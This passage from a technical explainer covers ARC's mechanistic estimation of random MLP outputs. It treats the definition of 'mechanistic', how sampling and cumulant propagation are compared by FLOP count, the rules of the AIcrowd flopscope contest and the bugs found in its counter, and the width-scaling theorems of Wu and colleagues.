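The claim is strong because it applies to every architecture. Take any M and define a new architecture M′ that receives m independent inputs, runs M on each and returns the average output. M′ has the same expected output as M, takes m times as long to run, and has a variance m times smaller. Matching one run of M′ therefore means matching m runs of M, which is the original requirement with ε² = 1/m. If m is 1,000, answering 0 misses the target by a factor of 470.

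The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that the main version "almost follows" from the version without ε. It doesn't fully follow because the version without ε guarantees an estimator for each M′, which may mean a different estimator for each m, with a different constant hidden in its running time. The main version needs a single estimator that works for all m. ARC kept ε in the main version because it makes the link to sampling easier to see.

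### What counts as mechanistic

Plain sampling satisfies the clauses about time and error, at least on average over its draws. Only the requirement that G be mechanistic keeps the principle from being trivially true, so nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until someone defines "mechanistic" exactly. Results about particular algorithms, such as a theorem bounding the error of cumulant propagation, do not depend on that definition.

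The Alignment Research Center explains the word "mechanistic" by contrasting deduction with induction. A mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the structure of the network, and this derivation gives a reason for the answer. Someone who uses sampling infers by induction that there must be some reason why the outputs are what they are, but learns nothing about that reason.

ARC's main example is a network for which π contains only a simple argument, such as mean propagation, that the average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has the outputs for 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and no structural evidence about the others. If n is 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

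That seems unreasonable, because after 100 ones in a row almost anyone would bet on another. And if the network does return 1 on every input, the estimate is wrong by almost the largest possible amount. Under the principle, this error is not allowed, because a constant output has variance 0, which makes the error bound 0 and requires G to be exactly right. ARC holds that a network that always returns 1 must do so for a reason that can be explained briefly, and that G should answer 1 once it has that explanation and not before. In this example, G's success therefore depends entirely on whether π supplies the explanation.

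Winer reports that ARC's more recent rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior, "for any object". The phrase "for any object" extends the rule from the network to its parts. If neuron A in layer 6 and neuron B in layer 8 are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a distribution of layer-4 activations that it worked out mechanistically. Without this extension, the rule would allow an estimator to do a little analysis at the start and then sample everything else.

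Winer illustrates the rule by asking what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, so that the problem is to estimate the average of λ over about a billion numbers. Suppose we check 1,000 of them, and their values add up to −40. Sampling divides −40 by 1,000 and gives −0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number doesn't help predict its value at another. Checking a number therefore changes only that number's contribution to the average, so the estimator divides −40 by 2³⁰ and gives about −0.00000004.

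If the assumptions are right, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, while sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03, a thousand times larger. If they are wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible, and the estimator would need an explanation of what the assumptions left out. Winer notes that the first assumption has been proved and that the second, unproven when he wrote, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

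The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offers an easier rule of thumb: an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. ARC admits that this is not entirely correct. The estimator for λ may choose its 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic, because it draws no conclusion from them about the rest. An estimator that checks every millionth number and reports the average uses no randomness, but it isn't mechanistic, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

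A harder case comes from ARC's own work. Cumulant propagation needs the averages of certain functions of a single Gaussian variable Z, each built from the activation function. With ReLU, these averages have exact formulas. With tanh and GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU), Wu and colleagues use Gauss–Hermite quadrature. This method evaluates the function ψ at fixed points x₁, x₂, … and takes a weighted sum of the results,

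E[ψ(Z)] ≈ w₁ψ(x₁) + w₂ψ(x₂) + … ,

where the points and weights come from a standard family of polynomials. Wu and colleagues base the rule on a polynomial with 100 roots. Nothing in it is random, so it passes the rule of thumb. But it does estimate an average from a function's values at a limited number of points, and in a footnote they concede that it is "arguably not 'sample-free'" and so not a mechanistic way to compute the integral. They leave the question for later work.

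Extrapolating from the chosen points is reasonable because it relies on a known property of the function. We know from their formulas, not from the values at those points, that the functions here are very smooth and grow no faster than a polynomial. A Gauss–Hermite rule with m points gives the exact answer for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, so the method in effect replaces ψ with a polynomial that agrees with it at those points and integrates that polynomial exactly. However, the program uses the formula only to get the values at those points, and it would give the same answer for any other function that shared them.

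The answer has little effect on ARC's results, because the quadrature applies only to a known function of one variable, never to the network, and the main experiments use ReLU. Wu and colleagues also thank Ekene Ezeunala for work on a mechanistic way to compute the same quantities for GELU. The answer matters more for the definition, because quasi-Monte Carlo, which Wu and colleagues treat as a form of sampling, also averages a function over well-chosen points, but in 256 dimensions instead of one. A formal definition would have to say whether the two methods differ in kind and, if so, where the boundary is.

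A method can use a network's internals without being mechanistic. In the transformer experiments that Hilton described, ARC's best method that used the model's internals still began by running the model on samples. It split the final activations from each run into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, so n runs yielded n² artificial examples. The pairing relies on an independence assumption, but the method also assumes that the sampled parts are typical of the unsampled ones, which Winer's rule forbids. In ARC's work on random products, the estimator has to store a simplified version of a complicated function. It could do this by recording the function's values at random points, but ARC similarly rules that out as not mechanistic.

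Real data needs an exception, since reasoning from the weights can't show how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. In ARC's post, Winer answers that an estimator may learn about the inputs from samples as long as its analysis of the model is mechanistic. Training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the natural world this way unless someone has tampered with the data.

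This can also improve accuracy. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean μ, and the model computes x². Averaging x² over T samples has a squared error of (4μ² + 2)/T. Since the average of x² is μ² + 1, we could instead use the samples to estimate μ, then square that estimate and add 1. The squared error is then about 4μ²/T when T is large. If μ is 1, this reduces the error by a third with the same data.

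### Cleverer samplers

Plain sampling is a weak baseline, and some very simple methods beat it. Antithetic sampling, for example, runs the network on each random input x and also on −x. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and flipping the sign of x flips the sign of every first-layer preactivation z, the z/2 terms cancel when we average the two outputs. For a random MLP with one hidden layer, those terms account for about 1 of the total variance of 1.36. The average over a pair therefore has a variance of about 0.36, compared with 0.68 for two independent runs. At equal compute, an estimator that only matches plain sampling would have almost twice the mean squared error of antithetic sampling.

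Some readers of ARC's post raised a broader form of the objection. They argued that importance sampling and similar methods also exploit structure, and that understanding the network could help us design even better ones. On this view, the gains come entirely from exploiting structure, whether or not the final method draws samples.

ARC replied that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat every sampling method, because it can exploit whatever structure the sampler exploits. It backed this up with an argument that turns any cleverer sampler into a case of plain sampling. Let Est(M_θ, r) be a sophisticated sampler, where r stands for all the random bits it uses, and suppose that it is unbiased, so that its average over r is the true expected output of M_θ. Now define a new architecture by

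M′_θ(x) = Est(M_θ, x).

Each run of M′ runs the whole sophisticated procedure once, using the random input to M′ as the procedure's random bits. With ε = 1, the principle implies that M′ has a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as the sampler and has a squared error no larger than the sampler's variance. Since M′ and M have the same expected output, this estimator also works for M, so the sampler no longer has an advantage over mechanistic estimation.

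Suppose, for example, that an event has probability 10⁻⁶, so the output of one plain run has a variance of about 10⁻⁶. An importance sampler could draw from a distribution in which the event is a thousand times more common, and count each occurrence as 1/1,000 to compensate. Its average would still be 10⁻⁶, but its variance would be only about 10⁻⁹. When applied to M′ instead of the original network, the principle therefore requires a mechanistic estimator to match a variance a thousand times smaller.

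The argument also works for samplers with some bias b. A mechanistic estimator for M′ estimates the sampler's average, which is off by b, and adds its own error, typically no larger than the sampler's standard deviation s. In the worst case the two errors have the same sign, and the squared error (b + s)² is at most twice the sampler's own squared error, b² + s². ARC says only that the conclusion "almost follows", because the argument has the same gap as the version without ε. The principle might give a different estimator for each sampler and each number of samples, with no common limit on the hidden constants.

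A more important premise is that the principle holds for every architecture. If M is an MLP, M′ is generally not one. With importance sampling, M′ is a program that draws inputs from a new distribution, runs the MLP and reweights the result, and it may also compute gradients. An estimator designed for MLPs may not be able to analyze such a program. ARC's reply therefore defends the general conjecture by assuming it in full.

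A theorem about random MLPs does not establish that premise, even when M′ stays very close to the original network. For antithetic sampling, M′ is an MLP twice as wide as the original. Half of its first layer uses the weights W₁ and the other half uses −W₁, and the later layers contain two copies of the original weights side by side. Because its weights are mirrored, duplicated or zero, they are not independent Gaussian draws, so a theorem that assumes independence does not apply.

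Such a theorem can still help if it proves a large margin over plain sampling. A method that beats plain sampling by a factor of ten also beats any sampler that improves on plain sampling by less than ten. The theorem doesn't show whether the method beats samplers with a larger advantage, so that comparison has to be proved or measured directly.

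## How computation is counted on both sides

A method's margin over plain sampling depends on how we measure computation. Wu and colleagues use asymptotic running time in their theorems and FLOPs in most of their experiments, and also report some results in wall-clock time. The same two methods can rank differently under these measures.

### Running time, FLOPs and seconds

Asymptotic running time describes how running time grows with the network's width n, ignoring constant factors. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², which takes O(n²/ε²) time. Wu and colleagues also treat the depth L as a constant. The result does not depend on the hardware or the programmer, but it favors methods whose running time grows slowly with width, even if they are slow at the widths people use.

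One of ARC's algorithms shows how much the constants matter. For a network of width n, cumulant propagation with maximum order K works with an array of n^K numbers, one for each combination of K neurons. When K is 3 or more, a "factorized" version gives the same answers while storing the array in a compressed form of size n^(K−1). Asymptotically, this makes it n times faster, which would be 256 times at width 256. But with K = 3 and four hidden layers, it uses only about 5 times fewer FLOPs at that width. By the published formulas, this advantage disappears at about 27 hidden layers, because the factorized version's FLOP count grows with the square of the depth.

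FLOP counts include constant factors and are the same on every machine. However, they count operations equally even when hardware performs them at very different speeds, and they ignore memory. At width 256, the full array of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion entries, which take 17 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Sampling needs much less memory because it can process one input at a time and keep a running total for each output neuron.

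Wall-clock time includes everything a user has to wait for. It favors whichever method suits existing hardware and has had the most engineering work. That is usually sampling, which consists mostly of large matrix products, which GPUs do best. Wu and colleagues chose FLOPs as their default to make the comparison depend less on implementation details.

### The rules in ARC's paper

Wu and colleagues started from the FLOP counter in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. It counts matrix products but not entrywise arithmetic, such as adding two arrays entry by entry. This omission would have favored ARC's method, which does a lot of entrywise work at each activation function, while sampling does very little. They therefore added entrywise additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions to the count. They describe the heavy entrywise work as a practical weakness of their method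 and believe future work can correct it.

The FLOP counts also assume ordinary matrix multiplication throughout, which takes about 2n³ FLOPs for two n × n matrices. There are faster methods, such as Strassen's algorithm, which splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block products instead of eight. When it is applied repeatedly, the number of operations grows as roughly n^2.81. Excluding such methods does not obviously favor either side, because sampling could use them too. If we put n inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix, n forward passes become a series of products of n × n matrices, which these methods can speed up.

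The most debatable rule is that Wu and colleagues exclude the FLOPs used to compute duplicate entries in symmetric tensors, even though ARC's code does compute them. The covariance of neuron i with neuron j equals the covariance of j with i, so only about half the entries of a covariance matrix are distinct. The distinct share is about 1/6 for third-order cumulants and about 1/24 for fourth-order cumulants. For entrywise operations, Wu and colleagues multiply the FLOP count by the distinct share.

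The reduction for matrix products is smaller because the intermediate results are less symmetric. The program carries a covariance matrix Σ through a weight matrix W by computing WΣWᵀ. The first product, WΣ, is not symmetric, so it takes 2n³ operations. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives a symmetric result, so an efficient program would compute only half of it, in n³ operations. The total is 3n³ instead of 4n³, which gives an adjustment factor of 3/4.

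For third-order cumulants, the program applies W three times, once for each index of the array, and each application costs 2n⁴ without a discount. After one application the array is still symmetric in the two indices that W has not yet changed, so half its entries are distinct. After two it is symmetric in the two changed indices, so the share is again 1/2. After three it is fully symmetric, and the share is 1/6. The average of these shares is 7/18. For order d, the general formula is

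adjustment factor = (1/d) · [1/(1!(d−1)!) + 1/(2!(d−2)!) + … + 1/(d! 0!)],

which gives 5/32 for order 4. These are limits for very wide networks, but at width 256 they are already accurate to about 1%.

### Whether the symmetry credit is fair

Without the credit, the computation counted for carrying the cumulants through a weight matrix would be 1.3 times as high at order 2, 2.6 times at order 3 and 6.4 times at order 4. The credit therefore most helps the ARC estimates that are most accurate and use the most computation.

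The main argument for leaving these operations out of the count is that they are exact duplicates. A better program could skip them without changing the answer, and a FLOP count is supposed to measure the algorithm rather than the quality of the code. Wu and colleagues do not lower the count further to reflect more elaborate ways of multiplying symmetric arrays, which might need even fewer operations.

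However, the program that the count describes has not been written. Symmetric storage also makes memory access less regular, so the saving in time could be smaller than the saving in FLOPs.

Sampling gets no similar credit, although it also does redundant work. After a ReLU, about half of the activations are zero, and multiplying a weight by zero adds nothing to the result. In the discussion of AIcrowd's *Flopscope v0.8.0 Release Candidate Available!*, contest participant jamespayor noted that skipping the zeros reduces the computation by a factor of 2 when passing samples through a network. In a network with four hidden layers, this reduction applies to four of the five weight matrices, since the Gaussian inputs to the first are not zero. A forward pass would then take 3/5 of the standard count, and sampling could do about 1.7 times as many runs for the same compute.

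The credit is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a strict comparison would also give sampling its credit. This would not reverse the hundredfold advantage that ARC's method has at some budgets, but it could change which method does better where the two are close.

### The break-even sample count

The cost of cumulant propagation is a polynomial in n and L. Wu and colleagues ran their counter on a few small networks, fitted the polynomial, and checked that it gave the exact count for other sizes. For covariance propagation (K = 2), the leading terms they publish are 7n³L + 26n²L. With width 256 and four hidden layers, that is

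7 × 256³ × 4 + 26 × 256² × 4 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁸ FLOPs.

One forward pass through the same network takes 655,360 FLOPs, so covariance propagation uses as much compute as about 730 forward passes. It therefore beats sampling on this network only if its variance-normalized MSE is below 1/730, or about 0.0014.

The same calculation gives a break-even sample count for each version of the method:

| Method | Leading terms of FLOP count | FLOPs at n = 256, L = 4 | Break-even sample count |
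|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 4n²L + 66nL | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 2 |
| K = 2 | 7n³L + 26n²L | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 730 |
| K = 3, basic | (7/3)n⁴L + 252n³L | 5.7 × 10¹⁰ | 87,000 |
| K = 3, factorized | 30n³L² + 39n³L | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 16,000 |
| K = 4, basic | (5/4)n⁵L + 224n⁴L | 9.3 × 10¹² | 14 million |
| K = 4, factorized | 24n⁴L² + (79/3)n⁴L | 2.1 × 10¹² | 3.2 million |

These figures are approximate because the published polynomials omit smaller terms, and the count for a particular experiment can differ. In a rare-event test with K = 3 and the same width, Wu and colleagues compared the factorized method with 5,695 samples at a similar number of FLOPs, less than half the number of samples implied by the polynomial.

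The break-even count also rises with width, because the compute needed for covariance propagation grows as n³, while that for a forward pass grows only as n². At width 1,024, covariance propagation uses as much compute as about 2,900 samples, so it has to be four times as accurate as at width 256 to break even.

A more efficient program would lower the break-even count. For K = 3 and K = 4, the first coefficient of the basic method is exactly the discounted FLOP count for multiplying by the weights (for example, 6 × 7/18 = 7/3). For K = 2, that step takes only 3n³ of the 7n³ FLOPs per layer. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* lists a version of covariance propagation that takes about 404 million FLOPs at width 256 with eight layers, which is almost exactly 3n³ per layer. ARC's polynomial gives about 950 million for the same network. At 3n³ per layer, the break-even count with four hidden layers would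 fall from 730 to about 310.

### Wall-clock time on GPUs

Wu and colleagues also timed their methods against sampling on Nvidia B200 GPUs, using networks of width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers. Their methods still beat sampling with two hidden layers, but overall they do worse against sampling when compute is measured in seconds rather than FLOPs.

They attribute the gap to the code, which spends most of its time on a small fraction of the FLOPs because it carries them out inefficiently in pure Python. It also computes all the duplicate entries that the FLOP count leaves out. They expect more work on the code to bring the two measures much closer, especially in wide networks, but have left this for later.

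The explanation is plausible, but it remains a prediction until someone writes the faster program. According to the paper's main text, almost all of the FLOPs are typically in matrix products and similar operations. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix on counting, which puts a "large portion" of them in entrywise operations. The published polynomials suggest that the entrywise share depends on K. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the lower-order term, where entrywise work would mostly appear, is about 1% of the total for K = 2 but 30% for the basic method with K = 3. Better code for the matrix products alone might therefore not be enough at higher orders.

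### A counter for a public contest

In May 2026, ARC opened a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average activation of each neuron within a fixed compute budget. ARC wanted a counting scheme that gave little advantage to heavily optimized code, so entrants could focus on the algorithm.

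AIcrowd built flopscope to count computation. It replaces NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, and calculates each operation's floating-point operation (FLOP) count from the array sizes before running it. Flopscope does not run an operation that would exceed the budget. According to AIcrowd's *FLOP Counting Model*, the count is the same on a laptop and a server and does not depend on how busy the machine is.

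Flopscope also weights entrywise operations differently. It counts an exponential as 16 times as many FLOPs as an addition, because computing an exponential takes many basic instructions. The sample output in AIcrowd's *flopscope* also shows 16 FLOPs for drawing a Gaussian random number. Drawing 256 of them for one input therefore adds 4,096 FLOPs to a forward pass of 655,360, or about 0.6%.

The definition of a FLOP changed during the contest's development. The early documentation counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, whereas ARC's paper counts two. Flopscope later switched to two, which doubled the FLOP count of matrix products relative to entrywise work. This probably explains why AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gave the warm-up round's budget as 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, while AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026)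 gave it as 6.8 × 10¹⁰. Under their respective conventions, both budgets cover about 65,000 forward passes.

Flopscope's treatment of symmetry resembles ARC's. If a program multiplies an array by its own transpose, flopscope detects that the result is symmetric and counts about half the operations. Entrants can also label an array as symmetric to get a lower count. Until AIcrowd fixed the error, flopscope kept using the lower count for a symmetric array even after a program had overwritten it with asymmetric data.

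The contest counts fast matrix multiplication differently from ARC's paper. A call to the standard multiplication function counts as the usual number of FLOPs, but entrants can write out a Strassen-type method as a series of smaller operations, and then only those operations count. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, describes one entrant who reduced a set of matrix products from 82 billion FLOPs to 49 billion this way, including the extra additions. The entry relied mainly on running chosen inputs through the network, so the sampling side had a lower FLOP count than it would under ARC's rules.

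### Computation outside the counter

During the first phase, entrants could also use ordinary Python, other libraries and their own compiled code, none of which flopscope could count. AIcrowd charged for this work by the second. If an entry used F counted FLOPs and spent R seconds outside flopscope, its cost was

C = F + λR, with λ = 10¹¹ FLOPs per second.

AIcrowd intended this rate to be unfavorable, so that entrants would do their serious computation in flopscope. Even a little ordinary Python could add substantially to an entry's charged compute. One entry in jamesrahenry's survey spent 0.17 seconds per network outside the counter, which was less than 0.4% of its running time but 12% of its charged compute.

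However, the rate undercounted the computation done by optimized code, because it corresponds to roughly one processor core and entrants' programs could use 16 virtual processors at once. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) reports that some entrants took advantage of this by running efficient Monte Carlo sampling outside the counter, in some cases with specially compiled numerical libraries. Most of the entries that AIcrowd checked did not do this.

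AIcrowd then limited entrants' programs to one physical core. A participant, thylinao, replied that the limit reduced the problem but did not solve it, because a modern core can do 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per second on large matrix products. Uncounted arithmetic could therefore still use about half as much of the compute budget as the same amount of counted arithmetic.

*Recommendation*, a forum post by another participant, raised a second problem. Identical programs received quite different scores at different times because their running time depended on how busy the grading machines were. The post argued that the score should depend on the algorithm, not the hardware. Its most far-reaching proposal was to measure compute only by counted FLOPs and forbid any substantial computation outside that count.

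### Errors in the prices

Some entrants found ways to do more arithmetic than flopscope counted. At first it counted 32-bit and 64-bit operations the same, so a program could pack two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit number and get two results from one counted operation. Complex numbers allowed a similar trick. AIcrowd responded by doubling the count for 64-bit arithmetic and counting complex operations by the real-number operations they contain.

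AIcrowd's principle for the first phase was to count operations that compute on values but not those that move them, which let entrants replace some computation with uncounted lookups in a large table. AIcrowd later counted 1 FLOP for each element copied and 4 for each element looked up or sorted.

Participants also reported errors in individual functions. williawa warned in *There is a bug in flopscope.numpy.linalg.solve that undercounts batched right-hand sides* that the top-ranked entry at the time relied on one such error. AIcrowd confirmed the error, fixed it and regraded the affected entries.

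Jamesrahenry's survey reports that a participant, mliston, found a subtler error near the end of the phase. Flopscope sometimes counted the multiplications in an operation but not the additions, which roughly doubled the number of samples an entry could use within its compute limit. Mliston disclosed that their best public score depended on the error, and had not put that entry forward for the final evaluation. Another participant had checked the standard ways of multiplying arrays and found no undercounting, but the error occurred only in unusual cases that the check did not cover.

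A program can pack 32 true-or-false values into a single integer and process them all at once, which reduces the counted compute to 1/32 of the usual amount. AIcrowd allows this loophole because Flopscope cannot distinguish it from ordinary integer arithmetic, but ARC may adjust or disqualify an entry that uses it mainly to get around the budget.

These cases matter because an undetected error that counts only half the compute used by matrix products lets a sampler draw twice as many samples, which halves its MSE. A small lead in the first phase could therefore come from counting errors as much as from the algorithm.

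### The rules for the second phase

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) adopts rules close to those in the forum proposal. All computation must go through flopscope, and the rules ban compiled code, other numerical libraries and parallel threads. AIcrowd no longer converts running time into FLOPs, so it measures an entry's compute only by its counted FLOPs.

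Programs may still spend up to 0.4 seconds per network on uncounted work such as running loops and deciding which operation to call next. If a program exceeds this limit, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros. Programs also may not do substantial arithmetic within the 0.4 seconds. AIcrowd checks for this automatically and has a person review any case that remains unclear.

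The new rules make the compute counted for an entry independent of the hardware, but the count is still only as accurate as the amount of compute flopscope assigns to each operation. The rules also do not make the contest fully consistent with ARC's paper, because they do not forbid implementing a Strassen-type multiplication in flopscope operations.

### Costs that neither side pays

Both ARC's paper and the contest count only the computation that turns a given network into an estimate, not the work of designing the method. Leaving out the design work favors mechanistic estimators, because they take years of research and sampling takes a few lines of code. One contest entrant reported using billions of tokens of language model output to develop an entry. The design work happens only once, however, so it becomes negligible if people use the method on enough networks.

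The computation used to fit constants in advance is also not counted. The contest allows entrants to include data files, such as lookup tables and trained networks, and loading them adds nothing to the count. Jamesrahenry describes an entry with 90 fitted coefficients, and another that used a small neural network with about 52,000 parameters, trained on thousands of random MLPs. A third participant built a training set of about 500,000 MLPs. If the training data consist of averages obtained by sampling, an estimator can benefit from billions of uncounted forward passes. ARC's cumulant propagation avoids this problem because its formulas are derived mathematically.

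The count also excludes the computation used to find the true answer for scoring. For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues' 2³⁴ reference samples take about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly 24 million times as many as covariance propagation. In the contest's first phase, the reference answers used about 15,000 times as much sampling as the budget allowed. This exclusion is reasonable because someone who only wants an estimate doesn't need the reference answer.

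For a trained network, the time spent finding an explanation would not count toward the computation used for an estimate either. ARC would allow that search to take about as long as training, which could easily be more computation than sampling would need to answer a single question about the network. The search would be worthwhile only if the same explanation helped to answer many questions, or questions about events too rare to sample.

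## What has been proved for wide random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for wide enough random MLPs, cumulant propagation takes no more time than sampling to reach a given error, up to a constant factor. They also proved that a factorized version is faster than sampling by at least a factor of the width n when the error tolerance is small. Both proofs require polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The factor of n depends on which statistics the method tracks and how long each step takes.

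### Cumulants and why they shrink

Cumulants are summary statistics that split the joint behavior of several random quantities into contributions from single quantities, pairs, triples and so on. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The third-order cumulant is whatever remains of the average of XYZ after means and covariances have contributed their share:

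E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The same pattern defines the cumulants of every higher order. The average of a product is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the factors into groups, and each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. For Gaussian quantities, all cumulants of order three and above are zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

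The output of a ReLU is far from Gaussian: with a standard Gaussian input, its third cumulant is about 0.33. But the next layer adds up n such outputs with random weights, and by the central limit theorem, the sum is nearly Gaussian. If the outputs xⱼ were independent, the third cumulant of the sum with weights wⱼ would be w₁³κ₃(x₁) + … + wₙ³κ₃(xₙ). Each weight is about 1/√n in size, so each term is about n^(−3/2). The weights have random signs, so the terms largely cancel, and their total is about √n · n^(−3/2) = 1/n in size.

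The outputs are slightly dependent, but Wu and colleagues prove bounds of the same size without assuming independence. The square of an order-r cumulant of the sums entering a layer, averaged over random weights, is O(n^(1−r)). If every neuron in the cumulant appears an even number of times, the weights enter only through even powers, so their signs no longer cancel and the bound is O(n^(2−r)) instead. For example, the squared covariance of two different neurons is about 1/n, while a neuron's variance does not shrink as n grows.

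These bounds show how many orders the method has to track. If it stops at order K, the largest cumulants it ignores have order K + 1, and their squares are about n^(−K). But when K is odd, K + 1 is even, and cumulants whose variables come in pairs, such as κ(X, X, Y, Y), are too large to ignore, so the method also tracks their sum. For K = 1, this sum is the layer's total variance, which is why mean propagation carries an average variance along with the means. The sum is enough because the next weight matrix mixes all the neurons, which averages out most of the differences between their variances.

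### Passing cumulants through a layer

The calculation starts from the Gaussian inputs, which have variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants. The step through a weight matrix W is exact. It multiplies an order-r array by W once along each of its r indices, which takes time of order n^(r+1). At the maximum order K, the time is of order n^(K+1), which dominates the running time of the basic method.

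The activation function is harder because it is not linear. Wu and colleagues approximate it with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is Gaussian. For ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the expansion starts

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.40 + 0.50z + 0.20(z² − 1) + … .

The method makes a separate expansion for each neuron, based on the estimated mean and variance of its input. A general formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs in terms of the expansion coefficients and the cumulants of the inputs. If two neurons have standard Gaussian inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

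0.25c + 0.08c² + … .

At width 256, c is typically about 1/16, so the c term is about 0.016 and the c² term is about 0.0003. Covariance propagation (K = 2) keeps only the c term. For general K, the method drops terms whose squares are of order n^(−K) or smaller. Other researchers have computed these covariances exactly, but Wu and colleagues' error analysis implies that the extra precision would hardly matter in wide random networks.

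When the same neuron appears more than once, c is a variance and the series cannot be cut off this way, so the method treats the square of the activation function as another activation function. If A and B are the outputs of two different neurons, then

κ(A, A, B) = κ(A², B) − 2κ(A)κ(A, B).

Every cumulant on the right involves A or A² at most once, so the method can safely truncate the expansions there.

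The final answer contains only means, so higher-order cumulants matter only through their effect on later means. A covariance between two neurons changes the variance of the sums in the next layer, which changes the average output after ReLU. A third-order cumulant skews a sum, which also shifts that average. The activation function creates new third-order cumulants even from exactly Gaussian inputs. For three neurons, one contribution to the third-order cumulant is the covariance of neurons 1 and 2 times the covariance of neurons 2 and 3, which is about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n.

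Much of this method predates the work of Wu and colleagues. Frey and Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of ReLU outputs in 1999, and later researchers added covariances. Wu and colleagues extend the approach to any order and prove how fast the error falls as width increases.

### How the factorized version saves a factor of n

At K = 3, the basic method multiplies an array of n³ third-order cumulants by the weights, which takes time of order n⁴. But the new third-order cumulants at each layer come mostly from products of covariances, so a few n × n matrices are enough to describe them. The factorized version stores three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and J columns. The cumulant of neurons a, b and c is the sum over all columns j of

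A(a, j) · B(b, j) · C(c, j),

averaged over the six orderings of a, b and c.

The method passes these cumulants through a weight matrix W by replacing A, B and C with WA, WB and WC, without needing to write out the full array. This takes time of order n²J, or n³ when J is proportional to n.

Each activation step adds 6n columns. Of these, 4n hold new terms from the activation formula, and 2n correct the entries in which a neuron appears more than once. At width 256, the three matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers after the first hidden layer, while the full array contains 16.8 million. The columns accumulate from layer to layer, so the total time is of order n³L², compared with n⁴L for the basic version.

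For every K of 3 or more, the same approach reduces the time from order n^(K+1) to order n^K at fixed depth. It does not help at K = 2, where multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights takes order n³ time. Tracking cumulants up to third order (K = 3) therefore also takes order n³ time, the same as tracking covariances alone.

### The two theorems

Theorem 5.1 of Wu and colleagues fixes the number of hidden layers L and a polynomial activation function for each layer. The weights of a network of width n are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The tolerance ε(n) may depend on the width. It must lie between 0 and 1 and shrink no faster than some power of n, which means that for some fixed k, ε(n) ≥ n^(−k) at all sufficiently large widths. The theorem states that a single estimator G exists such that, for every such tolerance and every output neuron, as n grows:

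- G's squared error, averaged over the random weights, is O(ε²).
- G runs in time O(n²/ε²).

Theorem 5.2 also requires ε² = O(1/n²), so the tolerance must be at least as strict as the typical error of an average over about n² samples. G can then run in time O(n/ε²).

Sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation, which satisfies Theorem 5.1, matches this up to a constant factor. The factorized version, which satisfies Theorem 5.2, is faster by a factor of n.

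The condition on how fast ε shrinks allows ε = n^(−5), for example, but not ε = 2^(−n). It guarantees that one maximum order K is enough at all widths, so factors that depend on K count as constants.

The error bound is an average over networks, so the estimate for a particular network can be worse. Errors far above the bound are rare, however, since the proof bounds all the higher moments of the error as well as its mean square. For example, the probability of an error n^0.1 times larger than the typical bound falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

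The proof goes through the network layer by layer, starting from the input, whose cumulants are known exactly. If the squared errors in the estimated cumulants are O(n^(−K)) at one layer, the activation step can add errors only by dropping small terms or by combining earlier errors with true cumulants. The size bounds keep both within O(n^(−K)). The next weight matrix mixes the errors with random signs, so they don't build up with width. The constant in this bound may grow at each layer, which is one reason the theorem fixes the depth.

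Polynomial activation functions make the proof easier because their Hermite expansions have finitely many terms. ReLU's expansion has infinitely many terms, and Wu and colleagues do not expect the resulting formula for cumulants to converge at any fixed width. They expect the weaker result that stopping after a fixed number of terms leaves an error that shrinks at the right rate as the network gets wider. Edgeworth expansions, the standard corrections to the central limit theorem, behave this way.

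ReLU also causes difficulty at small variances. If a neuron's input has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the second Hermite coefficient is about 0.40/σ, and some later coefficients grow even faster as σ approaches 0. A proof would have to show that neurons with a tiny input variance are too rare to cause a problem.

Wu and colleagues also prove a conditional theorem for any activation function where the truncated expansion is accurate enough, its coefficients are stable and the true cumulants are small enough. They verify these conditions for polynomials and believe they hold much more generally. Their main experiments use ReLU networks, for which the guarantee is still a conjecture, though a well-motivated one.

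### Where the factor of n comes from

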